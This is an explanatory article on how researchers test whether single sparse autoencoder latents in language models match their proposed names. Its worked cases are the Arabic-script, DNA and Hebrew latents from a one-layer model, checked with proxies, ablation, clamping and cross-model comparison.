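# In-depth investigations of single sparse autoencoder latents

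## What a latent is and what an investigation of one tries to show

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large stock. Each part is called a latent, and the whole stock is called a dictionary. Some latents respond to things a person can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or the Golden Gate Bridge. In an in-depth investigation, researchers propose a name for whatever one latent responds to and test how well the name fits.

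Many papers call latents "features". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "feature" only for a concept the model itself works with, and "latent" for the learned unit that may encode it. The distinction matters because the match between the two is usually in doubt.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or sometimes fragments of a single character. At every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In the part of a layer called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each number is the output of one neuron. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in simple designs, outputs zero if the sum is negative. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for every token that might come next.

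Studying such a model one neuron at a time, by looking at the text that activates each, often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Image models also have polysemantic neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) discusses one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and reports no subtle property shared by cats and cars that would explain it. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

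The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a fixed mixture of many neurons. The mixtures overlap and interfere, but the interference does little harm as long as the concepts seldom occur together, as with Korean text and HTTP requests. Each neuron therefore takes part in many mixtures.

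Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case in which a model has one on-off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron responds to one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training to reduce the loss favours a polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues then stopped trying to build models with readable neurons and instead decomposed the activations of an already trained model.

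### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write **x** for the activations at one token, a list of 512 numbers if the layer has 512 neurons. The autoencoder works in two steps. Its encoder computes an activation for each latent *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of learned weights with one row per latent, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A latent is therefore either off, at exactly zero, or on with some positive strength. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents that are on:

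$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, of length one, is the latent's decoder direction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises each latent's activation in proportion to its size, which drives most latents to zero at most tokens, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. When a dictionary has more directions than neurons, the same activations can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favours sums that use few latents. Neither term measures meaning or the model's predictions.

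A made-up example with two neurons shows how a latent switches on. Let $\mathbf{b}_d$ be (1, 1), and give the latent encoder weights (0.6, 0.8), an encoder constant of −1 and the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). At the first token, the neurons' activations are (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting $\mathbf{b}_d$ leaves (0.5, 0.5), the weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and adding −1 gives −0.3, so the latent stays off. At the next token, the neurons' activations are (4, 5). Subtracting $\mathbf{b}_d$ leaves (3, 4), the weighted sum is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and adding −1 gives the latent an activation of 4. If every other latent is off, the decoder returns (1, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 4.2). This is (0.6, 0.8) below the true values, and real autoencoders also leave errors of this kind. Both neurons were active at both tokens, so checking whether either one was active would not have shown that the latent switched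 on.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as the combination of its encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and its decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Examples of text that activates the latent are evidence only about the encoder weights.

### Five claims about one latent

For each latent they studied closely, Bricken and colleagues set out to establish five claims.

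1. When the latent is active, the named concept is usually present (specificity). If this fails, the latent has other meanings as well, and the autoencoder has reproduced the problem it was meant to solve.
2. When the concept is present, the latent is usually active (sensitivity). If this fails, nobody can take an inactive latent as a sign that the concept is absent.
3. The latent has a fitting effect on what the model does next. If this fails, it may reflect a pattern in the text that the model makes no use of.
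4. The latent does not correspond to any single neuron. If this fails, a search through the neurons would have found the same thing without an autoencoder.
5. A similar latent appears when researchers train an autoencoder on a different model. If this fails, the latent may be an accident of one training run.

In work on latents, specificity means the share of a latent's active cases in which the concept is present, which statisticians call precision. In statistics and medicine, specificity is the true-negative rate, the share of cases without the condition that a test correctly clears. The two measures can differ greatly when a concept is rare. Suppose that 1,000 tokens in a million belong to some concept, and that a latent is active on 800 of them and on 999 of the others. Its sensitivity is 80% and its true-negative rate is 99.9%, but the concept is present in only 800 of its 1,799 active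 cases, or 44%, so the latent would fail the first claim.

Bricken and colleagues put most of their effort into specificity, since a latent that is active only in one rare kind of text cannot be polysemantic in the usual way. Sensitivity needs a separate test, because a collection of activating examples leaves out the texts where the latent should have been active but was not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling each latent's activating examples and counted how often the latent was active on them. Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, 82 (about 6%) were active on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found most of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from real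 examples, so poor imitations do not explain most of the misses. The 6% share is small, but the test had already excluded most of the sampled latents as too rare or too dependent on longer context.

The third claim is needed because training uses only the activations, so a latent could follow some regularity in the text that doesn't affect the model's output. A readable set of examples also doesn't establish that the autoencoder learned anything meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with core components frozen at random values produced latents with interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained ones.

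Researchers therefore intervene, in two main ways. Ablation removes a latent's contribution by replacing **x** with $\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$, and the rest of the model runs on the altered activations. In the two-neuron example, this turns (4, 5) into (1.6, 1.8). If the latent's name is right, the model should get worse at predicting text of the named kind. Clamping, also called steering (or pinning, in the 2023 paper), holds the latent at a chosen value and leaves the other latents and the unexplained remainder as they were. If 4 were the highest activation on record, clamping the latent to ten times its maximum would mean setting it to 40, and (4, 5) would become (25.6, 33.8). That value is far above anything the latent reaches on ordinary text. Clamping shows what a direction can make the model do, but it is a worse guide than ablation to what the latent contributes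 in normal use.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who developed the method in parallel, describe a latent in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that is active mostly on apostrophes, with some weak activity on other punctuation. Ablating it mainly lowers the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". But it doesn't activate on many other apostrophes, and two other latents activate on those in words like "we'll" and "don't". The latent therefore has good specificity but poor sensitivity if it is named "apostrophe". A failed check can result from a poor name as easily as from a flawed latent, and here "apostrophe before an s" would be a better name.

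### Earlier studies of single neurons

Researchers were testing single units closely before they had sparse autoencoders. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units to predict Amazon product reviews one byte at a time, and found that one unit tracked whether the writer was pleased. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. They also clamped this neuron, fixing it at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews, which were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes this as a dial on the sentiment of the text.

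The 2020 study of curve detectors is the closer model for the later work. Curve detectors are neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curved lines at particular angles. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week studying them for *Curve Detectors* (2020), but spent months. For one neuron, a researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images were sampled from the whole range between strong inhibition and strong response. Images that strongly activated the neuron nearly always showed a curve. Weak activations came from a mix of images, and were so much more common that a plain count made the neuron look unselective. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size, because they reasoned that larger activations affect the network more. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

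Bricken and colleagues adopted both practices, sampling at every activation level and weighting by size. Their specificity claim is close to what the curve study called purity, the absence of a meaningful second function. The fifth claim comes from the conjecture in *Zoom In* that similar features form in different models. The curve study also used hand-made test inputs, drawings of curves and sharp corners, to see where a neuron stopped responding. Later work on code latents used hand-made inputs too, in the form of short programs with planted bugs.

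### The two models and their numbering

Most of the closely studied latents come from two papers by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The 2023 paper uses a deliberately small model, a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies, A and B, on the same public text collection from different random starting weights. For each copy, they trained autoencoders of several sizes on about eight billion activation vectors. They mostly analyzed run A/1, which has 4,096 latents, eight per neuron. Because the model has only one layer, a latent's effect on the next-token scores is nearly proportional to its activation, which makes the third claim much easier to check than in a deep model.

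A label such as A/1/3450 gives the model, then the autoencoder run, then the latent's number within that run. The number is only an index, so latent 3450 in one run has no special connection to latent 3450 in another. Neurons have labels of the form A/neurons/489.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in public use. They took activations from the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) at the middle of the network. Their three dictionaries hold 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, though many in the larger two are never active. Latent labels shorten these sizes to 1M, 4M and 34M, so 34M/31164353 is latent number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. On average, fewer than 300 latents are active at a token, and together they account for at least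 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained.

Templeton and colleagues tried to establish two of the five claims, specificity and influence on behaviour, for individual latents in Sonnet. They compared latents with neurons over random samples rather than case by case. They largely left sensitivity open because they had no unbiased way to generate text about an abstract concept, and because a latent may stand for something narrower than its name suggests.

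Both teams picked latents that were easy to test. A program can recognise Arabic letters or strings of A, T, C and G, so it can check a latent against millions of tokens. Bricken and colleagues note that it would be difficult to write a similar program for text about fantasy games, a subject their dictionary also covers.

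## The Arabic-script latent: five checks on one case

Bricken and colleagues describe the latent A/1/3450 in the most detail. It is active on text in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages that use the Arabic alphabet, so its proposed name is "Arabic script" rather than "Arabic". Testing that name for specificity and sensitivity requires an independent way to determine whether each of millions of tokens comes from text in Arabic script.

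### A score for Arabic script

Hand labelling would be slow because only 0.13% of the training tokens, or about one or two in every 1,000, are in Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues instead wrote a proxy, a simple computed score that stands in for whether text is in Arabic script. It uses Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number and groups the characters of a script into blocks. Arabic letters lie in a few known ranges, such as U+0600 to U+06FF, so a program can recognise them by number.

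The score for a string *s* is a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{score}(s)=\ln\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)}$$

The log-likelihood ratio is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data at large. Bricken and colleagues chose a logarithm because a latent in this model adds to the next-token scores, which are on a logarithmic scale, so they expected activations to follow log-likelihoods.

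Estimating the numerator directly would take a statistical model of Arabic writing. Bayes' rule avoids the need for one:

$$P(s\mid\text{Arabic})=\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Dividing both sides by $P(s)$ leaves

$$\text{score}(s)=\ln\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

How common the string is no longer matters. The denominator is the share of Arabic script in the data, estimated from a random sample. The numerator is 1 if every character in the string belongs to an Arabic block and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. For whole characters, the proxy therefore takes only two values. With $P(\text{Arabic})$ at 0.0013, a fully Arabic string scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6, and a string with even one non-Arabic character scores ln(10⁻¹⁰/0.0013), or about −16.4.

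Intermediate scores come from characters that the tokenizer has split. Computers store most Arabic letters as two bytes, and the tokenizer often turns each byte into a separate token. The letter ث, for example, becomes `\xd8` followed by `\xab`. A single byte of a letter belongs to no Unicode block, so Bricken and colleagues sampled random occurrences of each such token and used the share that came from Arabic script. A token scores 5.95 if half of its occurrences are Arabic and 2.0 if 1% are. The score falls below zero only when the share is under 0.13%, the rate for tokens in general.

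A token's final score also takes in the text before it, since a latent's activation at one token may depend on earlier ones. The program scores several strings of different lengths, all ending at the token in question, and keeps the highest result. For a whole Arabic letter this changes nothing, because the token alone already has the maximum score of 6.6. It also means that an English word earlier in the sentence cannot pull the score down. For the second half of a split letter, the longer string settles the matter: `\xab` is ambiguous alone, but `\xd8` and `\xab` together form a complete Arabic letter and score 6.6. (Length matters more in the random-string proxy for DNA, where evidence builds up from token to token.)

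The proxy makes errors in both directions. Spaces and full stops are not in any Arabic Unicode block, so it counts them as foreign even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, and a latent active on them appears less specific than it is. Taken literally, the rule can also count foreign text as Arabic. The Cyrillic letter Ы ends in the same byte as ث. If the tokenizer splits Ы into its two bytes, the pair scores −16.4, but the program keeps the higher score of the byte `\xab` alone, which is positive if more than 0.13% of that byte's occurrences are Arabic.

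### How specific the latent is

Of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, 81% are in Arabic script by this proxy, about 620 times the base rate of 0.13%. The share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so weak activations still carry a good deal of information about the script.

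Three quarters of the weakest activations still fall on tokens that the proxy classifies as non-Arabic. Some of these may be spaces and punctuation inside Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that their latents in general may point in slightly different directions from the ideal ones, with the mismatch appearing mainly at low activations. They also accept that some low activations may reflect real polysemanticity. The 25% figure alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

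They argue that the weak activations matter less than their number suggests. Their evidence is the activation-weighted plot from the study of curve detectors, in which a token with an activation of 6 counts six times as much as a token with an activation of 1. Suppose the latent's mean activation were 4 on Arabic tokens and 1 on the rest, which are made-up averages. Out of 100 active tokens, the 81 Arabic ones would contribute 324 units and the other 19 would contribute 19, so Arabic script would account for 94% of the total. In the plot for the real latent, most of the total activation comes from Arabic script.

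The weighting is well justified in a one-layer model because a latent's effect on the next-token scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. In a deeper model, later layers can amplify or suppress a small signal. Bricken and colleagues say that the case for the weighting in deeper models rests on conjecture and rough arguments, except for activations small enough that proportionality must hold.

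Whether the weighting is appropriate also depends on how the latent is used. Discounting weak activations is reasonable when studying what the latent contributes to the model's predictions. But if the latent is used to detect Arabic script, and any activation above zero counts as a detection, about one detection in five is a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 5 would cut false alarms to 2%, but it would also miss every Arabic token on which the latent is only moderately active.

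### How much Arabic script the latent misses

High specificity is compatible with almost any sensitivity. In a million typical tokens, about 1,300 are in Arabic script. If the latent were active on 1,600 tokens, 81% of them would be 1,296, and it would catch nearly all the Arabic. If it were active on only 400, the same 81% would be 324 tokens, and it would miss three quarters. In general,

$$\text{sensitivity}=\text{specificity}\times\frac{\text{share of tokens on which the latent is active}}{\text{share of tokens in the script}}$$

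so the 81% and the 0.13% leave one quantity undetermined.

Bricken and colleagues measured sensitivity and specificity jointly by computing the Pearson correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy (thresholded at zero) over 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.74, which they call substantial, but they do not convert it into a sensitivity.

The correlation does set a minimum for the latent's sensitivity. If a latent fired only on Arabic script, and equally strongly on every Arabic token it caught, its correlation with a yes-or-no proxy for so rare a script would be almost exactly the square root of its sensitivity. False alarms and uneven activations can only lower the correlation, so a correlation of 0.74 requires a sensitivity of at least 0.74², or about 55%. If the latent were simply on or off, the correlation would be close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity,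 and the sensitivity would be 0.55/0.81, or about 68%. The 68% is only a rough guide because real activations vary in strength, but the 55% minimum holds for any pattern of activation. Both figures assume that the proxy labels tokens correctly.

Other latents are active on some of the tokens that A/1/3450 misses. In the randomly chosen examples, A/1/3450 is inactive on five occurrences of the prefix ال ("al-"), the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another latent specific to Arabic script, A/1/3134, is active in exactly those places. When a letter is split into multiple tokens, A/1/3450 is typically active only on the last token, while A/1/3399 is active on the first. A fourth latent, A/1/1466, also responds to Arabic and related scripts.

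This division fits what the model has to predict. After `\xd8`, the next token must be a byte that completes a letter. After a completed letter, the next token can begin another letter or be a space or a full stop. Latents with different decoder directions can produce these different predictions. A more exact name for A/1/3450 would therefore be something like "the end of a character in Arabic script, except in the prefix al-".

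A gap in one latent is therefore not necessarily a gap in the dictionary, though anyone who monitored A/1/3450 alone would still miss every "al-" of this kind. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) cites these Arabic-script latents as an earlier case of several latents covering a topic together. It concludes from later work on Claude 3 Sonnet that one latent's sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the whole dictionary captures a concept. The evidence that neighbouring latents fill the gaps in A/1/3450 consists of examples and does not include a combined sensitivity for the four latents.

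### Three tests of what the latent does

Bricken and colleagues used three procedures to check that the model makes use of A/1/3450.

They began with its logit weights, the estimated amounts by which the latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. To calculate them, they followed the latent's decoder direction through the rest of the model:

$$\text{logit weights}=\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

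The direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron. The table $W_{\text{down}}$ converts it into the 128 numbers of the residual stream, $\pi$ subtracts their mean, $L$ approximates the rescaling in layer normalisation, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ converts the result into one weight per vocabulary token. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the weights have no natural zero. Bricken and colleagues shifted the weights so that their median is zero, and left out tokens that almost never occur.

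The resulting histogram has a large peak at zero and a much smaller one far to the right, which contains the tokens that the latent promotes most. These appear to be Arabic characters and byte tokens that help form them, especially `\xd8` and `\xd9`, the first bytes of many Arabic letters. The autoencoder's training used no information about next-token scores, so this match between what activates the latent and what it promotes is evidence that the model uses the latent.

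Logit weights can overstate a latent's importance, however. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or the latent might be active only where other parts of the model make Arabic tokens extremely unlikely. The approximation of layer normalisation might also be poor. Ablation addresses all of these problems because it measures changes in the model's actual predictions. Bricken and colleagues ablated the latent at every token of a text and recorded how the probability of each token changed. In a one-layer model, the MLP's output at a token affects only the prediction of the next token, so each change is easy to trace to its cause.

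In one short text, the latent was active on every token. Ablating it worsened the model's prediction of every token in Arabic script and improved its prediction of the full stop. Ablation also worsened predictions of Arabic script in examples from the top of the activation range and from about half that level, with larger effects where the latent was more active. The only tokens the latent made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

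These results show the direction of the effect on individual texts, but not how much of the model's overall skill with Arabic script depends on this latent. Three related latents remain in place during the ablation and may support some of the same predictions.

The text in the ablation examples was already in Arabic script, and much of the model was presumably predicting more of it. The latent might only have strengthened those predictions, without being able to produce Arabic script by itself. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested it in a text where nothing else suggests Arabic. They gave the model the prefix "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which even a model this weak continues predictably, then clamped A/1/3450 at its highest observed value and sampled continuations. They report that text generated with latents clamped in this way matches the latents' interpretations.

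The first token sampled after the "10" is the clearest evidence in such a run, because the context before it contains only digits and commas. Once the model produces an Arabic character, that character becomes part of the context, so later tokens can reflect both the clamped latent and the way other parts of the model ordinarily respond to Arabic text.

### Looking for the same thing in a neuron

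Bricken and colleagues looked in several ways for a single neuron that responds as the latent does.

They first searched for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 texts that activate them most strongly. Only one of the 512 neurons qualified, and it had just one such text. Eighteen of its other texts were in English and one was in Cyrillic script.

Next they examined the latent's decoder direction, which has one coefficient for each neuron. Twenty-seven neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest are all negative, meaning that the latent, when active, lowers those neurons' values in the reconstruction. If the latent were a copy of one neuron, one coefficient would be close to 1 and the others close to 0. A direction of length one spread evenly over 512 neurons would have coefficients of about 0.044. The 27 largest therefore stand out from an even spread,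 but no small group of neurons dominates.

Such a spread seems common. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda describes training an autoencoder on a different one-layer model. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the autoencoder's decoder directions, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread across many neurons.

A latent whose direction is spread across many neurons could still match a single neuron, since the many coefficients might largely cancel and leave a sharpened version of that neuron's response. To check this, Bricken and colleagues used some 40 million examples to find the neuron whose activations correlate best with the latent's. They trusted this method more than picking the neuron with the largest coefficient. In earlier experiments, it had occasionally found a similar neuron that the coefficients did not reveal,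 possibly because neurons operate on different scales.

The neuron that most closely matches the latent is A/neurons/489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic script makes up only a small fraction of the text that activates it. Many of the tokens it promotes most appear to be Russian and Korean, while its weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on average and sometimes negative. Superposition would explain the mixture, since a passage is rarely in Russian, Korean and Arabic at once.

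Bricken and colleagues conclude that the latent would be effectively invisible to anyone who studied the model neuron by neuron. But the information is present in the neurons taken together, and a researcher who already suspected that the model tracked Arabic script could train a simple classifier to look for it. The autoencoder found it without labels.

### The counterpart in a second model

A/1/3450 could still be an accident of one training run. To check this, Bricken and colleagues used model B, the copy that started from different random weights. They searched its matching autoencoder, B/1, for the latent whose activations correlate best with those of A/1/3450 over about 41 million tokens.

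The best match for A/1/3450 in B/1 is B/1/1334, with a correlation of 0.91, well above the median of 0.72 for A/1's latents and their best matches in B/1. B/1/1334 also responds to Arabic script, and ablating it has similar effects. At activations between 0 and 1, it is more specific to Arabic script than A/1/3450 is. Since a latent for the same script can have fewer weak non-Arabic activations, those of A/1/3450 are at least partly a peculiarity of one model or one autoencoder.

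The two latents' logit weights agree much less, with a correlation of only 0.23, but the latents still affect the output similarly because both strongly promote Arabic tokens. In a scatter plot of the weights, with one point per vocabulary token, the Arabic tokens form a cluster in the top right corner. Nearly all the other tokens lie in a round cloud near zero, where a token's weight in one model is only weakly related to its weight in the other.

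Noise in the weights of the many other tokens can hide close agreement on the tokens that matter. Suppose that 1% of the vocabulary is Arabic, that both latents raise those tokens by 5.5 units on average, and that every token's weight also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent in the two models. The correlation between the two latents' weights is then only 0.23. Activations are less prone to this problem because both latents are inactive on the great majority of tokens, where their activations are exactly zero and therefore match.

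Bricken and colleagues attribute the cloud to interference. Every latent affects the vocabulary tokens through the residual stream, which has only 128 dimensions in this model, far fewer than the number of tokens. The tokens' directions therefore overlap, so raising the scores of Arabic tokens unavoidably shifts the scores of many others a little, even though the ideal weights for those tokens would be zero. If this is right, the unwanted weights should depend on how each model happened to arrange its directions and so differ between the two models, while the useful weights should be similar in both.

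Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced this pattern in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, where they could check the explanation. They trained a very small network to compress 100 concepts into 20 dimensions and recover them, then trained a second copy from a different random start. To tell useful connections from interference, they measured how much the network's error changed when they removed each connection. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the interfering ones in one copy were unrelated to those in the other, much as in the scatter plot for the Arabic-script latents. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and they stopped training early because this matched the 2023 results more closely. With longer training, the interfering connections became more structured but still differed between the two copies.

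*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* provides more direct evidence by applying a similar removal test to another one-layer language model trained on real text. The latents come from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's output raised its prediction loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Most of the connections therefore mattered very little, as the interference explanation implies.

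Unwanted weights can also be large. One latent in that model responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest logit weights are on tokens in Arabic script. These weights have little effect on the output, and the effect they do have makes predictions worse. A researcher who read only the logit weights might have named it an Arabic-script latent. Another latent, for Chinese text, shows the same pattern as A/1/3450. Its largest weights include those on bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights improve the model's predictions. The size of the weights alone does not distinguish the two cases. For A/1/3450, the proxy and the ablations rule out this kind of mistake, since the latent is active on Arabic script and the model predicts that script less well without it.

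## The DNA and Hebrew latents: when the test misses the concept

Some of the Arabic-script latent's apparent errors, such as those on spaces, may be errors in its proxy. When a latent and its proxy disagree about a token, either one may be wrong, and someone has to read the text to find out which. Bricken and colleagues did this for a DNA latent, A/1/2937, and in less detail for a Hebrew latent, A/1/416.

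### A proxy for DNA

A/1/2937 is active on long strings of the capital letters A, T, C and G, which stand for the four bases of DNA. These are ordinary Latin letters, so Unicode blocks are no help in recognising them. Bricken and colleagues instead compared how likely a string would be as random DNA with how likely it is in the training data:

$$\text{score}(s)=\ln\frac{\prod_{c\in s}P(c\mid\text{DNA})}{\prod_{t\in s}p(t)}$$

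The numerator gives each character in the string a probability of 1/4 if it is one of the four letters and close to zero otherwise (10⁻¹⁰ in the matching proxy for base64, a way of writing binary data as text). The denominator multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in the training data.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one in every 100,000 tokens is CAT. Its probability as random DNA is (1/4)³, or 1/64, so it is about 1,560 times as likely in random DNA as in the data overall. Its score is the natural log of that ratio, about 7.4.

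That is still weak evidence, because DNA is rare. If one token in 10,000 were DNA (also an invented figure), a CAT picked at random would come from DNA only about 16% of the time. The rest would come from text such as mentions of CAT scans and headings in capitals. Bricken and colleagues therefore always scored groups of at least two tokens. Two CAT-like tokens in a row score 14.7 and three score 22.1, so the evidence builds quickly along a real sequence. An opening bracket followed by CAT scores about −11 if brackets make up 1% of tokens. Most scores fell into two well-separated groups, so the team kept only the sign of each score.

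The proxy misses DNA in any unusual format. Some documents print sequences in groups of three, as in "TGG AGT". If the token " AGT", with its leading space, also had a frequency of one in 100,000, this pair would score −8.3. Each further group adds another space and another penalty, so the proxy would never recognise such a sequence. The proxy may also give a positive score to text that isn't DNA, such as a run of capital A's that someone typed as a scream.

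### Where the latent and the proxy disagree

The correlation between the latent's activation and the sign of the proxy is 0.8, slightly higher than for Arabic script. By the same reasoning as in the Arabic case, the latent must be active on at least 64% of the tokens that the proxy labels as DNA. But most of the disagreements are at low activations, which contribute little to the correlation. All ten randomly chosen examples with activations above 6 were DNA. Below 6, the latent was often active where the proxy found no DNA.

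To see why, Bricken and colleagues drew random examples at four activation levels, including zero, and arranged them in a grid by whether the proxy had detected DNA. They report that in all but two of the disagreements, the latent did indicate a DNA sequence, but one that the proxy could not recognise, such as "TGG AGT". The proxy also fails on sequences with punctuation or missing bases.

The paper does not list the two exceptions, but two cases it discusses later seem to fit. In one, the proxy correctly detects DNA while the latent is inactive, and the latent activates on the next token. The latent may miss the first few tokens of a sequence, although by the end of a long one it is the only latent active. The dictionary has no other latent devoted to DNA that could cover this gap, whereas a separate latent covers the Arabic prefix "al-".

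Whether the late start is a flaw depends on the information available to the model at that point. The model processes text from left to right, while a person judging the example sees the whole sequence. At the first few letters, the model may have no more information than a reader who has seen only CAT, which could be DNA or an English word.

In the other case, the latent activates on the characters '- in the string 5'-TCT. Biologists write 5' to mark one end of a DNA strand, so these characters often come just before a sequence but are not part of it. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting the DNA that followed.

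### Naming a latent by its input or by its effect

The latent's activation on '- is a false alarm if the latent is named "DNA sequence", but correct if it is named "DNA comes next". The logit weights fit the second name well, since the tokens the latent promotes most are all combinations of bases, such as AGT and GCC.

Bricken and colleagues note that every latent in their model can be described both by the input that activates it and by the output it promotes. Their smallest dictionary has a latent, A/0/341, that is most active on the word "the" in mathematical text and is also active on words such as "special" and "this". All these words can precede a mathematical noun phrase, and the latent promotes words such as "denominator". A name based on this effect covers all the cases, while the name "'the' in mathematics" makes the activations on "special" and "this" look like mistakes. Names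 based on output are easiest to justify in a one-layer model, where no later layer can change what the latent contributes to the output.

Changing the name also changes which activations count as errors. Under the name "DNA comes next", activity on '- in the string 5'-TCT-3' is correct because a base follows, but activity on the final T is a false positive because a hyphen follows. An investigator who used whichever name suited each example could excuse both. A fair count needs one name throughout and a proxy that matches it. For "DNA comes next", the proxy must check the following token instead of the current one.

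The latent does not correspond to a single neuron under either name. DNA makes up a tiny part of the text that activates A/neurons/67, the neuron most correlated with the latent. The neuron with the largest coefficient in the latent's decoder direction has no DNA among its top examples.

### The Hebrew latent and its weaker correlation

Hebrew has its own Unicode blocks, so the script proxy works for it as it does for Arabic. The correlation between that proxy and the Hebrew latent, A/1/416, is 0.55, which shows only that the sensitivity is at least 30%. The latent is highly specific at strong activations, and its logit weights favour Hebrew letters and the bytes that form them. Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Hebrew among their top examples and found none.

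They describe several sources of disagreement. Many of the strong activations that the proxy counts as non-Hebrew appear to be on spaces and punctuation, the same problem as with Arabic. The latent is also weakly active on other things, especially languages in other non-Latin scripts. The proxy is right about these, because a latent named "Hebrew" should be off there.

The remaining source of misses is that another latent responds to split letters, as in Arabic. This latent, A/1/1016, is active on `\xd7`, the first byte of most Hebrew letters, and promotes the bytes that can complete a letter. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this may account for some of the cases that A/1/416 misses.

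By a rough calculation, splitting letters cannot by itself bring the correlation down to 0.55. If the tokenizer split every Hebrew letter in two and A/1/416 were active only on the second half, its sensitivity would be 50%. With no false alarms and equally strong activations, the correlation would be the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Uneven activations, false alarms or further misses must explain the rest of the drop. If false alarms were the only other cause, and the latent were simply on or off, about 40% of its activations would have to be on tokens that the proxy counts as non-Hebrew. Bricken and colleagues do not say how much each source contributes.

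Ablation can test whether one latent stands in for another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did this in *A is for Absorption* for the first letters of words, where the correct label is never in doubt. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", but a latent for the word "short" did. The researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated the active latents. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. They then took a direction in the activations for "starts with S" from a separate classifier and removed it from the "short" latent. After that, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect, so it had been supplying the information about the first letter.

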